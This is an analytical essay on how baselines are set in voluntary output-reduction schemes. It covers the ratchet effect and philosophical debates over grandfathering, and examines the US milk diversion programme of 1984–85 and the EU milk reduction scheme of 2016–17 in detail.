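# Fair baselines in voluntary output-reduction schemes, from milk and oil to AI training compute

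## What a baseline does in a voluntary scheme

In a voluntary output-reduction scheme, producers agree to make less than they otherwise would in return for payment, tradable permits, or the same commitment from their competitors. Governments have run such schemes for milk, greenhouse gases, electricity use and forest clearance. A group of oil-exporting states runs one for crude oil, and there are now proposals to cap the computation that companies use to train artificial intelligence models. All of these schemes need a baseline, which is the number from which reductions are counted.

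A baseline is the quantity of output against which a scheme measures a participant's reduction or cap. Administrators usually calculate it from the participant's own output over a set of past dates, called the reference period. A participant accepts its baseline at enrolment, when it joins the scheme. Some participants, called early restrainers, will have cut their output or held it down before enrolment. Depending on the dates in the reference period, the scheme may reward an early restrainer's earlier cut, ignore it, or leave the participant worse off than if it had never cut.

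Much of the difficulty comes from using a baseline for two purposes. The first is to estimate what a participant would have produced without the scheme, which the administrator needs in order to judge additionality (whether a reduction would have happened anyway). The second is to share out rights, since a participant with a higher baseline may produce more, or earn more for producing less. The same figure works for both purposes if a producer's output never changes, but not if the producer cut output before the scheme began, because an accurate estimate would then give it a smaller share of the rights for having cut early.

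The effect of setting a baseline too high depends on the type of scheme. Some schemes pay a participant for each unit it produces below its baseline, so a baseline set too high wastes money on reductions that didn't happen. Others cap a participant's output, normally at some percentage below its baseline. In these schemes, a baseline set too high creates slack in the cap, and if participants can trade their allowances, others can use that slack to produce more.

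### Two producers

Suppose producers A and B each made 100 units in year 1. In year 2, A cut to 80 for its own reasons and B stayed at 100. In year 3, both join a scheme that caps each participant at 10% below its baseline.

If year 2 is the reference period, A's cap is 72 and B's is 90. A has already cut 20 units and must cut another 8, and its cap is 18 units below B's, although B had cut nothing. If year 1 is the reference period, both caps are 90, so B must cut 10 units and A may raise its output by 10.

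The choice of baseline year also affects total output. Together the two producers made 180 units in year 2. A year-2 baseline lowers the permitted total to 162, whereas a year-1 baseline leaves it at 180, so the scheme achieves no reduction if A expands to its cap or sells its 10 spare units to B. An administrator who wants both the older reference period and the lower total can set the caps at 19% below the year-1 baseline, which gives each producer 81 units. The choice of year then affects only how the cut is divided. But B must now cut 19 units, rather than the 10 required under the year-2 baseline, and is free to stay out. If it does, only A remains in the scheme, and A already produces less than its cap. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary scheme to attract producers whose baseline exceeds what they would produce anyway.

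If the scheme instead pays $5 for each unit below baseline, a year-1 baseline gives A $100 a year for 20 units that it had already cut, so none of that reduction is additional. On a year-2 baseline, A collects nothing for those units, while B collects $100 by coming down to 80 in year 3. Both then produce the same amount after equal cuts, but only B has been paid. A may also find its next cut more expensive than B's. The political philosopher Carl Knight argues in *What is grandfathering?* (2012) that, among rich countries, the higher emitters probably still have cheap efficiency improvements available that the lower emitters have already made.

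Still, an administrator with a fixed budget has a good reason to refuse A. Money spent on the 20 old units buys no reduction, and it could have gone to B. Under a cap, the administrator spends no money by crediting A, but either B must cut more or the total reduction shrinks.

### The ratchet effect

So far we have assumed that A made its cut before anyone thought of a scheme. The situation is different if A can see in year 2 that a scheme is coming.

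The problem is an old one in the economics of planning. Soviet planners gave each enterprise an output target. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Ratchet Effect*, a manager who met the target received a bonus of 40 to 60 percent of monthly salary, and a larger one for exceeding it, but planners built any excess into the next year's target. Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that this practice weakened managers' incentive to make an effort now, and that capitalist firms have the same problem. Weitzman (1980) modelled the problem mathematically in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. In his model, an enterprise maximises its reward over many periods under uncertainty. Because an explicit rule ties future targets to current performance, the enterprise must weigh a higher reward today against a more ambitious target tomorrow. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole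 (1983) observe in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that Weitzman worked out the response to a given incentive scheme, which need not be the best one open to the planner.

A producer who expects an output-reduction scheme has the opposite incentive to the Soviet manager, who held production back because higher output would bring a more demanding target. The producer keeps production up because its baseline is an entitlement that grows with output.

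The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let *p* be the probability, in the producer's estimation, that its current output will become its baseline, and let *v* be the value to it of one more unit of baseline. Under a payment scheme *v* is the payment per unit, added up over the years the scheme will run. Under a cap at 10% below baseline it is 0.9 times the value of permission to make one more unit. Cutting a unit now costs the producer *c* in lost profit. The cut also lowers its expected baseline by *p* units, each worth *v*. The full cost of one unit of early restraint is therefore

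*c* + *pv*

If *c* is $3, *v* is $5 and *p* is 0.6, the prospect of the scheme raises the cost of restraint from $3 to $6.

The same term affects a producer that never considered restraint. Let *q\** be the output it would choose with no scheme in prospect, and suppose that profit falls by (*k*/2)(*q* − *q\**)² as output *q* moves away from *q\** in either direction, where *k* measures how steeply. The producer now maximises *pvq* − (*k*/2)(*q* − *q\**)², so it chooses *q* = *q\** + *pv*/*k*. Any positive *pv* raises output above *q\**, because the first few surplus units reduce profit very little.

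If producers learn, before they choose this year's output, that the reference period is a past year, nothing they do now can change their baselines. For current output, *p* is then zero, so the term *pv* drops out and the producer faces only the direct cost *c*.

This works only as far as producers believe the announcement. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied relationships in which one party cannot bind itself and can use its discretion to exploit what the other has revealed. An administrator has this discretion if it can promise a year-1 baseline and then reset baselines to recent output for the scheme's second phase. A producer that expects the reset will put *p* back above zero. The administrator may have a legitimate reason to reset. Brahm and Poblete (2025), writing about employees' pay, grant that setting goals from past performance can help an employer who knows less than the staff about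 their productivity. Recent output is likewise the best evidence an administrator can easily get of what a participant would now produce, so the administrator who cares most about additionality will be most tempted to reset.

A past reference period can still treat A unfairly. If the administrator announces at the start of year 3 that year 2 will be the reference period, nobody can manipulate the baseline any longer, but A still gets 72. A keeps its credit only if the reference period ends before its cut, and the credit can influence A's decision only if A knows about it before cutting. This is the reason for baseline protection, a promise that cutting early will not lower the baseline used in a later scheme.

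How much *pv* matters in practice is less certain than the algebra. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments with firms and workers that found substantial ratchet effects, which competition in the labour market nearly eliminated. *The Ratchet Effect: Theory and Empirical Evidence* used nine annual surveys of high-level managers, from 2011 to 2019, and found the reverse of what the theory predicts. After a good year, managers thought their next target was easier, and the pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Neither result is much reason to expect a weak ratchet effect in output schemes. A worker can take a rival employer's offer, but a dairy farmer or a power station usually faces a single national administrator, which may be a government that has not yet made any commitments.

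### Four ideas of a fair share

Looking at incentives does not settle what A and B can fairly claim. There are at least four competing principles. To make them easier to compare, the table keeps the total at 162 units and shows how each principle would divide it between A and B.

| Principle | A's allowance | B's allowance | Change from year-2 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts from the present | 72 | 90 | A −8, B −10 |
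| Respect for established use, fixed at year 1 | 81 | 81 | A +1, B −19 |
| Recognition of past restraint, by equal cumulative output over years 1 to 3 | 91 | 71 | A +11, B −29 |
| Equal allowances | 81 | 81 | A +1, B −19 |

The case for cutting every producer's current output by the same percentage is that jobs, equipment and customers depend on that output. Equal percentage cuts spread the disruption in proportion to current activity, and they require no ruling on any producer's history. They are also practical in a voluntary scheme, because large producers can walk away from terms they dislike. Knight calls the corresponding argument about climate treaties the realist justification, and he considers it weak as a claim about fairness. He writes that it may be permissible to accept the only deal on offer, but that this does not make the deal legitimate, just as extortion is not justified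 because it is permissible to pay protection money.

The principle of respect for established use is based on a longer period of past output. On this view, a producer that built up its output when doing so harmed nobody has some claim to continue, and a recent surge or dip should not change that claim. Most of the philosophical dispute has been about this principle.

Recognising past restraint has perhaps the strongest intuitive case of the four. A and B had identical records until A gave up 20 units, and a rule that then allots A less than B makes that sacrifice the reason for the smaller share. The case has further support where output adds to a lasting stock, as carbon dioxide emissions do. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes carbon emissions as zero-sum, since any unit that one party emits becomes unavailable to everyone else. A's restraint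 in year 2 therefore left 20 units of room for others. Equal shares of the cumulative total, as in the third row of the table, return that room to A. Meyer, in *Why Historical Emissions Should Count*, argues similarly that past emissions should affect present shares in so far as their consequences benefit people living now or later, though he finds compensation for past damage much harder to justify. The case is weakest on motive, because output falls for many reasons, and the accounts of a producer that lost its biggest customer may be indistinguishable from those of one that held back on purpose.

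The argument for equal allowances is that nobody made the atmosphere or a fish stock, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. In the table, equal allowances match the year-1 baseline only because A and B produced the same amount that year. If a producer C that has made 10 units every year joined them, and the three producers' combined output of 190 units were cut by 10% and divided equally, each would get 57 units. B would have to cut its output by 43%, while C could produce more than five times as much as before. A common compromise is benchmarking, which allocates rights by applying the same efficiency standard to every participant, regardless of its past performance.

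In *Just Emissions*, Caney (2012) rejects the arguments for equal emission rights per person, although he is an egalitarian. The argument from equal basic needs fails because needs differ. Some people live in colder places or depend on medical equipment. The argument from equal ownership of the global commons fails because the commons also includes seabed minerals, fish, satellite orbits and the electromagnetic spectrum, and equality would apply to their combined value. Caney holds that justice concerns a person's total package of goods, so someone with fewer emission permits may fairly have more of something else. This objection applies to every principle in the table, because each divides a single product in isolation, and an administrator who controls milk quotas, for example, cannot adjust the rest of the package.

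### The dispute over grandfathering

Grandfathering means allocating rights to produce or emit in proportion to past output or emissions. Any baseline drawn from a participant's own history involves some grandfathering. Philosophers have mostly opposed it. *Sharing the emission budget* sorts the principles for dividing emissions by the theories of justice behind them. It finds a broadly egalitarian basis for equal shares, historical responsibility and ability to pay, but not for grandfathering. Caney wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering.

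*A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens 2011) builds its case on John Locke's account of how people come to own land. Settlers may fence in plots of different sizes from an unowned commons, provided they leave enough and as good for others and take no more than they can use. The fencing stops once another plot would make somebody worse off. The resulting holdings are unequal, but the procedure was fair. Bovens applies the same steps to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Industries began using different amounts of it, harmlessly at first. Bovens argues that when the capacity ran short, the commons should have closed, with each user keeping a claim to its existing level of use.

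Bovens accepts that nobody can fence off part of the atmosphere, but points out that nobody can fence fish in a lake either, and that quotas relative to past catches give the fishers' claims a suitable form. He also accepts that nobody ended open access to the atmosphere in time. But he argues that if fruit farmers discovered too late that their orchards were draining a shared water source, a fair settlement would still give some weight to the investments they made before the shortage began. For him, the date that matters is when use began to do harm, whether or not anyone knew it at the time, though he does not claim to know that date. In his view, use added after it creates no claim, and developed countries that expanded their use after it have a duty to help others pay for mitigation and adaptation.

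This result gives a reason of justice, separate from the incentive argument, for choosing a reference period that ends well before enrolment. Participants earn nothing for output they add after the cut-off, so it seems they should lose nothing for output they give up after it.

Bovens does not think past use alone should determine future shares. If emissions per person in India and the United States stood at 1 to 100 when they were still harmless, he writes, fixing that ratio for the future would be "bordering on moral madness". He appeals partly to subsistence, equality and general welfare, which lie outside Locke's theory, and partly to an example from Robert Nozick's libertarian theory of property, in which all the wells in a district run dry except one. Nozick suggests that the owner may charge a monopoly price if the well survived through good care, but not if it survived by luck. Bovens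 infers that owners must still loosely meet Locke's two conditions after acquiring something, and that a serious breach of either can end their claim. Frozen emission quotas would commit such a breach by condemning late industrialisers to poverty. He concludes that shares should start unequal and converge over time.

The no-waste condition fits poorly with early restraint. Bovens treats long neglect as a ground for losing property rights, as when people who take a shortcut across an absent owner's land eventually gain a legal right of way. A has left 20 units of its established use idle, so on a strict reading its claim to them weakens with every year of restraint. An older reference period is meant to prevent this. One can reply that the idle units were hardly wasted, since they left more for others, but Bovens does not discuss the case.

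Knight objects to the foundation of the Lockean approach. Rights of first acquisition appeal to people because everyone holds them equally, but later generations find nothing left to acquire, and they have done nothing to earn what they inherit. He adds that emitting carbon does not look like the kind of act that could create an entitlement. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, a chapter in a 2017 volume edited by Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha, also rejects Bovens's justification but defends grandfathering on grounds of luck.

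Knight nevertheless defends a version of grandfathering. He regards strong grandfathering, in which past emissions alone fix future shares, as plainly wrong because it would deny poor countries the development they need. Weak grandfathering uses past emissions only to break ties. Knight favors moderate grandfathering, which treats past emissions as one reason for a larger share that other reasons may outweigh. He finds it in the Kyoto Protocol, which limited most rich countries to 92% of their 1990 emissions but allowed Australia 108% and Iceland 110%.

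Knight's (2013) positive argument in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* concerns the harm done by having to change. He imagines two equally rich parties, High and Low, who emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must come down to 10 tonnes between them. Equal shares would require High to cut 5 tonnes and Low none. A split of 6 and 4 requires cuts of 4 and 1, and very likely does less harm to welfare overall. Critics answer that this subsidises extravagance, as in Ronald Dworkin's example of Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste and then wants compensation for it. Knight replies that most high emitters are not like Louis. Many formed their habits before the 1990s, when few people understood climate change, and some live where a car is the only way to get to work. Critics also complain that generous shares lock high emitters into their habits. Knight answers that large cuts will hurt in the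 short term wherever they fall, so grandfathering can at least ease the transition. Emissions that the poor require for their basic needs take precedence, so grandfathering applies mainly among the rich.

If we treat A as Low and B as High, Knight's argument somewhat favours B, because B has further to come down. But his reply about Louis assumes that B didn't know better. Suppose B watched A cut in year 2 and kept its own output up because it expected baselines to follow. Then B chose its transition cost, much as Louis chose his taste for claret. The moral case for a recent baseline is therefore weakest when the ratchet effect gives participants the most reason to keep their output up.

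### Choices in setting a reference period

Actual schemes settle these matters through a few practical decisions. The choice of date is the most visible, but the length of the reference period can matter nearly as much. Knight points out that a single base year gives full weight to what happened 364 days ago and none to what happened 365 days ago, and that a cold country that had a warm base year would get too small an allowance in every ordinary year afterwards.

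Averaging over several years reduces the effect of such accidents. It also gives partial credit for early restraint. An average of years 1 and 2 gives A a baseline of 90 and B one of 100, so caps set 10% lower are 81 and 90, and A keeps half the credit for its cut. Averaging improves incentives less than it seems to. If a producer expects the baseline to be an average of *n* years that includes the current one, cutting output by one unit for one year lowers its baseline by only 1/*n* of a unit, and it loses *pv*/*n*. But a producer that keeps its output one unit lower through all *n* years loses the whole *pv*.

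The administrator can also adjust a baseline for a drought, a merger, a plant that opened halfway through the period, or a documented early cut. Adjustments can correct an injustice that would remain under a formula, but they also reward special pleading, and the administrator usually has to rely on the applicant for the facts. Knight makes a similar complaint about national climate targets, where governments have reason to overstate what cutting emissions would cost them.

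Finally, a legislature may set the baselines by formula, an official may set them at their discretion, or the participants may negotiate them. Some rules leave part of the choice to each participant, and a producer free to pick its own reference year will pick the year it produced the most. Since producers have their best years at different times, the baselines can then add up to more than the whole group ever produced in any one year.

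## The US milk diversion programme of 1984–85

In 1984 the US government began paying dairy farmers to sell less milk than they had sold in 1982. Enrolment opened a year after that reference period ended. During that year many farms grew and others shrank, so the terms were far better for some than for others.

### The surplus and the contract

The surplus came from a price guarantee. Under a 1949 law, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) paid a support price for all the butter, cheese and nonfat dry milk offered to it. The diversion programme was an attempt to shrink these purchases. *Effects And Administration Of The 1984 Milk Diversion Program* (1985), an evaluation by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that USDA bought 1.8% of the milk that farmers marketed in 1979 and 12.2% in 1983. The annual cost rose from about $247 million to about $2.7 billion.

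In 1982 Congress authorised USDA to take two deductions of 50 cents from the price of each hundredweight (100 pounds) of milk. Farmers who cut their sales could claim back the second. Court rulings delayed the second deduction until September 1983, and two months later Congress replaced the arrangement with direct payments.

The *Dairy and Tobacco Adjustment Act of 1983*, which became law on 29 November 1983, let farmers contract to sell between 5% and 30% less milk than a baseline for 15 months, from January 1984 to March 1985. USDA paid them $10 for each hundredweight of reduction. The baseline was a farmer's sales in 1982 or, if the farmer preferred, the average for 1981 and 1982. USDA could adjust it for a natural disaster, or for other factors if that was necessary to make it "fair and equitable".

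Farmers who had started selling milk after 1982 received no baseline, and those who had stopped producing before the Act passed could not claim payments. Both rules had an exception for farms transferred within a family. A farmer who had cut output early by selling the whole herd in mid-1983 therefore got nothing. To fund the payments, Congress imposed a new deduction of 50 cents per hundredweight on all dairy farmers, including those who did not join.

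### One farm with two histories

A farm that sold 10,000 hundredweight in 1982, the output of about 80 average cows, could contract to sell 20% less. It could then sell 8,000 hundredweight in 1984, and USDA would pay it $20,000 for that year. The payment would be the same whatever the farm sold in 1983.

Suppose the farm had shrunk by 15% in 1983, to 8,500 hundredweight. It has to cut only another 500. If milk sells for $12.10 a hundredweight (the 1984 support price of $12.60, less the deduction), the farm gives up $6,050 in sales to collect $20,000. $15,000 of that is for milk it had stopped selling before the programme began. It could also have contracted for a 15% cut and collected $15,000 without cutting any further.

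Now suppose the same farm had grown by 19% in 1983, to 11,900 hundredweight. The 20% contract requires it to cut 3,900 hundredweight and give up $47,190 in sales, again for $20,000. The farm gains only if it saves at least $7 in costs on each hundredweight it no longer produces. A 5% contract is even less attractive, because the farm would have to cut 2,400 hundredweight for $5,000 and need to save about $10 on each. If it stays out and keeps its sales at the 1983 level, it pays $5,950 a year in deductions, which help pay farms that have shrunk.

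In general, let *b* be the baseline, *q* the farm's recent yearly sales and *r* the fraction it agrees to cut. For each hundredweight of new reduction, the farm receives

10*rb* / (*q* − (1 − *r*)*b*)

dollars. This comes to $10 if sales have not changed since the reference period, $40 for the farm that shrank and about $5 for the farm that grew.

### Who joined

About 38,000 farmers enrolled, roughly a fifth of the country's commercial dairy producers. The USDA Economic Research Service reported that this was fewer than expected, possibly because farmers had little time to study the rules. On average, participants agreed to sell 23% less than their baselines. Their contracted reductions totalled 7.5 billion pounds of milk in 1984 and another 1.9 billion in the first quarter of 1985. By the end of May 1985, USDA had paid them about $955 million and collected about $875 million from the deduction.

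GAO surveyed samples of participants and non-participants by post. About 42% of participants had sold less milk in 1983 than in 1982, by an average of 15%, and 30% said that their earlier decline was a major reason for joining. Among non-participants, 37% had sold more milk in 1983, by an average of 19%. Half of the non-participants said a major reason for staying out was that they would have had to cut production too much. Participants also gave less self-interested reasons, with 49% saying they wanted to help solve the surplus, but they could easily have said this even if it had not influenced their decision.

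The totals show the same selection. Participants together sold 2.2 billion pounds less in 1983 than in 1982 and accounted for about 22% of the milk sold in 1983. Combined with national sales, these figures imply that participants' sales fell by about 7% in 1983, while other producers' sales rose by about 6%.

Lee and Boisvert, in *Factors Affecting Participation in the Milk Diversion Program*, tried to explain why enrolment ranged from 6% of dairy farms in Rhode Island to 41% in Florida. They expected fewer farmers to join where milk output had grown since the reference period, and also considered production costs, farm size and farmers' ages. Their models explained more than three-quarters of the variation between states, and the estimated effects were generally in the predicted direction. State averages don't show which farms within a state enrolled, so GAO's survey is more direct evidence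 of selection.

### How much of the reduction was additional

Participants had made 2.2 billion pounds of the contracted reduction before the programme started, so it could have bought at most 5.3 billion pounds of new reductions in 1984. GAO calculated that participants received about $220 million, or 23% of all payments, for the earlier reductions. The dollar figure may be an underestimate, because GAO based it on payments for 1984 and the same farms could also claim for early 1985.

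Some of those reductions would have happened anyway. GAO cited a USDA analysis of the first nine months of 1984, which covered about 60% of the milk sold in the country. In that analysis, about 45% of non-participants had also reduced their sales, and their combined reduction was about as large as the participants'.

GAO and Ronald Knutson, an economist at Texas A&M University, used output data from the 33 largest dairy states to estimate what would have happened without the programme. They fitted a straight-line trend to each state's output from 1976 to 1982, quarter by quarter, and extended it to 1984. They then calculated how far the actual change in output between 1982 and 1984 departed from the trend. Finally, they used regression to relate these departures to the percentage reduction that each state's farmers had contracted to make, allowing for milk prices and feed costs.

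For each percentage point of contracted reduction, output fell by about half a point relative to trend. Nationally, this gave a reduction of 3.74 to 4.11 billion pounds in 1984, or 50% to 55% of the contracted amount. GAO's explanation was that many participants would have continued to shrink without the programme, not that they had broken their contracts.

The estimate may be too high. The trend stops at 1982, so it leaves out declines that began in 1983. Farms that were already declining were the most likely to enrol, so a state with many of them could have had both high enrolment and below-trend output even if the programme had no effect. The regressions also explained only about a fifth of the variation in the departures from trend, so the narrow range of 3.74 to 4.11 billion pounds makes the result look more precise than it was.

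GAO attributed another 705 million pounds of reduced sales to participants keeping more milk on the farm. It estimated that the whole programme saved the government $614 million to $664 million in surplus purchases in 1984. At $10 per hundredweight, the reductions contracted for that year cost about $750 million, which was more than the savings. If USDA had paid nothing for the 1983 cuts, the cost would have been about $530 million, which was less than the savings, provided that the same farms had still joined and made the same new cuts.

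### After the contracts ended

Many participants had prepared to expand again. About 72% told GAO that they planned to sell more milk after the programme ended. To cut output, 83% had planned to send more cows to slaughter, but 45% had planned to change how much or how often they fed their cows, which is easy to reverse. By January 1985 the country had 44 young replacement cows for every 100 in the milking herd, the highest ratio on record.

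In March 1985, the month the contracts expired, USDA predicted that milk output for the year would be 1% to 3% higher than in 1984. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, output rose by almost 6%, to more than 2% above its 1983 level. The national herd had fallen from 11.1 million cows in December 1983 to 10.8 million in March 1985, but was back to 11.1 million by the end of the year.

*Supply Impact of the Milk Diversion and Dairy Termination Programs* (Dixon, Berry and Susanto, 1991) modelled monthly output in 21 states from 1983 to mid-1988 and also found that the diversion programme's impact was mainly short-term. The study had only one year of data from before the programme, so much of its comparison rests on later years, when lower support prices and another federal programme also affected output. *An Analysis of 1980s Dairy Programs and Some Policy Implications* (Bausell,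 Smith and Belsley, 1992) simulated federal policies with a model of the whole dairy sector. It found the policies "incomplete or impermanent in their effects" and concluded that a more aggressive reduction in support prices would have been effective.

The contracts were temporary, so a temporary effect does not necessarily mean the programme failed. According to GAO's *Federal Dairy Programs*, a summary of later testimony to Congress, of the options GAO had studied, a redesigned short-term diversion programme had the most potential to help the industry through a transition.

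### Was it wrong to pay for past cuts?

GAO advised Congress that any future programme should use a reference period chosen to avoid paying for earlier reductions. It suggested average production over the several years leading up to the programme, though the programme would then still have paid for part of an earlier cut. USDA officials replied that only a baseline from the period immediately before the programme would exclude such payments, and they wanted enough discretion to refuse them under any baseline. To use that discretion fairly, local officials would have had to judge why production had fallen on thousands of farms.

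A 1983 baseline, similar to the one the European Union later used for its own milk scheme, would have removed most of the waste, but it would also have changed which farms received the most. With a 20% contract, the farm that grew and added to the surplus would have collected $23,800, which is 40% more than the $17,000 for the farm that shrank and reduced it.

The incentive argument for an older baseline is fairly weak for this programme. Congress passed the Act with only a month of 1983 left, so farmers would have had little time to raise their output in response to a 1983 baseline. Some might have guessed earlier that payments were coming, because the 1982 law already rewarded reductions. The larger risk was a ratchet effect during the next surplus, when farmers who had seen the government use the latest year might raise output to get a higher baseline.

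The fairness argument is strongest for farmers who cut their sales in late 1983 to reclaim the second deduction. The government had offered them money to sell less, and a 1983 baseline would have penalised them for responding. However, the programme paid every farm that had shrunk, whatever the reason. GAO found that 62% of participants with less than five years in dairying had reduced their sales in 1983, compared with 42% of participants overall. The higher rate among newer farmers may reflect struggling businesses more than deliberate restraint. Another 10% of participants named an existing plan to cut back or leave dairying as a major reason for joining.

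A 1982 baseline was therefore an expensive way to avoid penalising farmers who had cut output early. It paid them in full for reductions they had already made, and did the same for farmers whose output had simply been declining. If Congress wanted only to avoid the penalty, it could have let a farm count its earlier cut towards its contract without paying for it. The farm in the example would still have had to reach 8,000 hundredweight, but would have received $5,000 for the 500 it had yet to cut. Fewer such farms would have joined, but those that stayed out would have received nothing for past reductions.

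Congress took GAO's advice when it created the Dairy Termination Program, which paid farmers to give up milk production for at least five years. GAO recorded that the programme used 1985, the period immediately before enrolment, as its reference period. Farmers bid for a payment per hundredweight of their 1985 sales. Those sales included January to March, the last three months of the diversion contracts, so participants who had cut their sales as agreed entered the new programme with lower baselines. GAO had warned of a similar problem in 1985, saying that past participants might be reluctant to join a new programme if its reference period included 1984.

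## The EU milk reduction scheme of 2016–17

In September 2016 the European Union began offering dairy farmers 14 euro cents for every kilogram they cut from their milk deliveries over three months, compared with the same three months a year earlier. The reference period ended less than nine months before enrolment, whereas the American programme had left a gap of a year. But many farmers had cut their output in the meantime, so the EU also paid for some reductions they had already made.

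The aid was a response to a milk surplus that followed the end of EU milk quotas in March 2015 and Russia's ban on imports of EU food. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1612* (2016), which set up the scheme, milk production in the EU, the United States and New Zealand grew by 3.6 million tonnes in the first four months of 2016, and extra exports absorbed less than 1% of the increase. Rothe and Weber (2018) evaluated the scheme in Germany for the federal agriculture ministry in *Evaluierung über die in Deutschland erfolgte Umsetzung der Milchmengenverringerungsmaßnahme sowie der Milchsonderbeihilfe*. They report that the average German farm price of milk fell to 22.83 cents a kilogram in June 2016.

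### The rules

The budget was €150 million, enough to pay for a reduction of 1.07 million tonnes. The Commission planned four overlapping reduction periods of three months each, the first from October to December 2016 and the last from January to March 2017. The scheme compared output in each period with the same months of the previous year, which accounted for seasonal changes. German milk output normally peaks in May, so with an early-summer baseline the scheme would have paid farmers for the usual autumn decline.

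Each applicant had to offer a cut of at least 1,500 kg, worth €210 in aid. The aid covered cuts of up to 50% of the farm's deliveries in the reference period. Applicants also needed to have delivered milk in July 2016, the latest month for which they could supply evidence. This excluded farmers who had sold their herds in June 2016, but a farmer who sold in August could still collect aid on half of the farm's reference-period deliveries.

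Farmers were paid for the amount they actually cut, at a rate that depended on how much of their authorised cut they achieved. Those who achieved at least 80% received the full rate. The rate was a fifth lower for those who achieved between 50% and 80%, and half as much for those between 20% and 50%. Farmers below 20% received nothing. A farmer authorised to cut 10,000 kg would earn €1,120 for cutting 8,000 kg but only €885 for cutting 7,900 kg.

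All four reference periods had ended before the Commission published the rules on 9 September, so no farmer could raise a baseline by producing more. Farmers also had no reason to wait before cutting. The Rural Payments Agency first published its guidance for British and Northern Irish farmers, *Milk Production Reduction Scheme* (2016), on 16 August, and a farmer who read it that day could start cutting immediately and keep the same baseline.

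### Three farms that made the same cut

Suppose three farms, Early, Middle and Late, each delivered 100,000 kg of milk a quarter, spread evenly over the year, and then permanently cut deliveries by 20%. Early made its cut at the start of July 2015, Middle at the start of May 2016, and Late, after enrolling, in October 2016. If all three join the first round, they receive the following aid.

| Farm | Deliveries, Oct–Dec 2015 | Deliveries, Oct–Dec 2016 | EU aid |
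|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80,000 kg | 80,000 kg | €0 |
| Middle | 100,000 kg | 80,000 kg | €2,800 |
| Late | 100,000 kg | 80,000 kg | €2,800 |

By the end of September 2016, Early had kept 100,000 kg of milk off the market, Middle about 33,000 kg and Late none. Yet Early gets nothing unless it cuts again, and it must come down to 60,000 kg to earn the €2,800 that the other two earn at 80,000 kg. The only difference between Early and Middle, both early restrainers, is that Early cut before the reference period and Middle cut after it. A farm that cut halfway through the reference period would have a baseline of 90,000 kg and receive €1,400 at 80,000 kg.

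The offer was also worth more to Middle than to Late, because Middle had already given up the revenue. At the June 2016 price, Late gives up 22.83 cents of revenue for each kilogram it stops producing and receives 14 cents in aid, so it gains only if it saves more than about 9 cents in costs. The saving it needed grew as prices rose during the autumn. According to an official paper quoted by Rothe and Weber, the German government thought the payment was generally too low to persuade committed milk producers to cut temporarily. It expected the aid to appeal to farmers who planned large cuts over the next two years, or who had already cut since the reference period.

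The Commission could have excluded Middle's old cut fairly easily. Applicants already had to submit a milk statement for July 2016. If they had also submitted one for July 2015, officials could have seen that Middle's deliveries were down 20% before the scheme began, and lowered its baseline to match. Only Late would then have received aid. Cuts that began in August would still have counted in full, so farmers could have acted as soon as they heard about the scheme.

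### Take-up and the second round

Across the EU, national authorities approved 48,191 applications. French farmers made 12,737 of them and German farmers 9,405, though Germany had the largest reduction, at 232,300 tonnes. In total, farmers claimed aid for 833,551 tonnes and received €111.6 million.

The first round nearly exhausted the budget, leaving room for only 12,199 tonnes of reductions. In the second round, farmers offered to cut about 97,880 tonnes. The Commission therefore multiplied every second-round offer by 0.12462762, the remaining room divided by the amount offered. It then closed the scheme, so the third and fourth rounds never took place.

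When a farm applied could thus matter more than how much it cut. If Middle applied by noon on 21 September, it could collect €2,800. If it applied in the second round, which closed on 12 October, it was authorised for 2,493 kg and could collect €349. The first deadline came only 12 days after the Commission published the rules, which probably favoured farms that had already made their cuts. Middle only had to send in its paperwork, whereas Late had to decide which cows to sell or how to change their feed, and risked losing aid if it misjudged the result.

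The budget could have covered every second-round application in full. Farmers' reductions totalled 18% less than the authorities had approved, which left €38.4 million unspent. Paying for the 85,700 tonnes that the coefficient removed would have cost about €12 million. The Commission could not have known the size of the shortfall in October, because farmers claimed payment only after their reduction periods had ended. It could have authorised more than the budget covered, but it would then have needed extra money if every farmer had met the target.

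### Would German farmers have cut anyway?

Rothe and Weber of the Thünen Institute, a federal research body, concluded that German farmers had already responded to low prices before the aid took effect. From June 2016, German milk deliveries were lower than Rothe and Weber expected for the season. In most German states, farmers had begun sending more cows to slaughter months before the scheme started. The price of German milk on the Italian spot market reached its low in May, and farm prices began to recover in July or August. The paid reductions did not begin until October, so they cannot have started the recovery, although they may have helped prices rise afterwards.

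The authors also cite a fall in deliveries among farmers who received no aid as a sign that the market was working without help. This evidence is weaker, because non-participants delivered only 0.7% less from October to December 2016 than a year earlier, while first-round participants delivered 24.9% less. The evaluation reports a larger decline of 5.1% among non-participants in the second round, but the tonnages suggest that this group includes first-round participants. Participants accounted for about 89% of the fall in national deliveries during the first round. That could mean that the aid caused most of the fall, or that the farms that joined were already shrinking.

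About 1,375 German recipients stopped producing milk. They accounted for 38% of the total reduction by German participants and received €8.8 million, or 28% of the German aid. Rothe and Weber regard this as a large windfall, although they note that their count of closures includes farms that passed to a new owner. They report that the number of German dairy farms had already been falling by 4.5% a year, or about 1,550 farms every six months, and that the rate rose only slightly from 2016. The aid may have brought some closures forward, but most of these farms would probably have closed soon without it. The Swiss dairy company Emmi also used a prior-year baseline and a 50% ceiling when it paid its suppliers to deliver less in March and April 2016, but it refused to pay farmers who were leaving the business.

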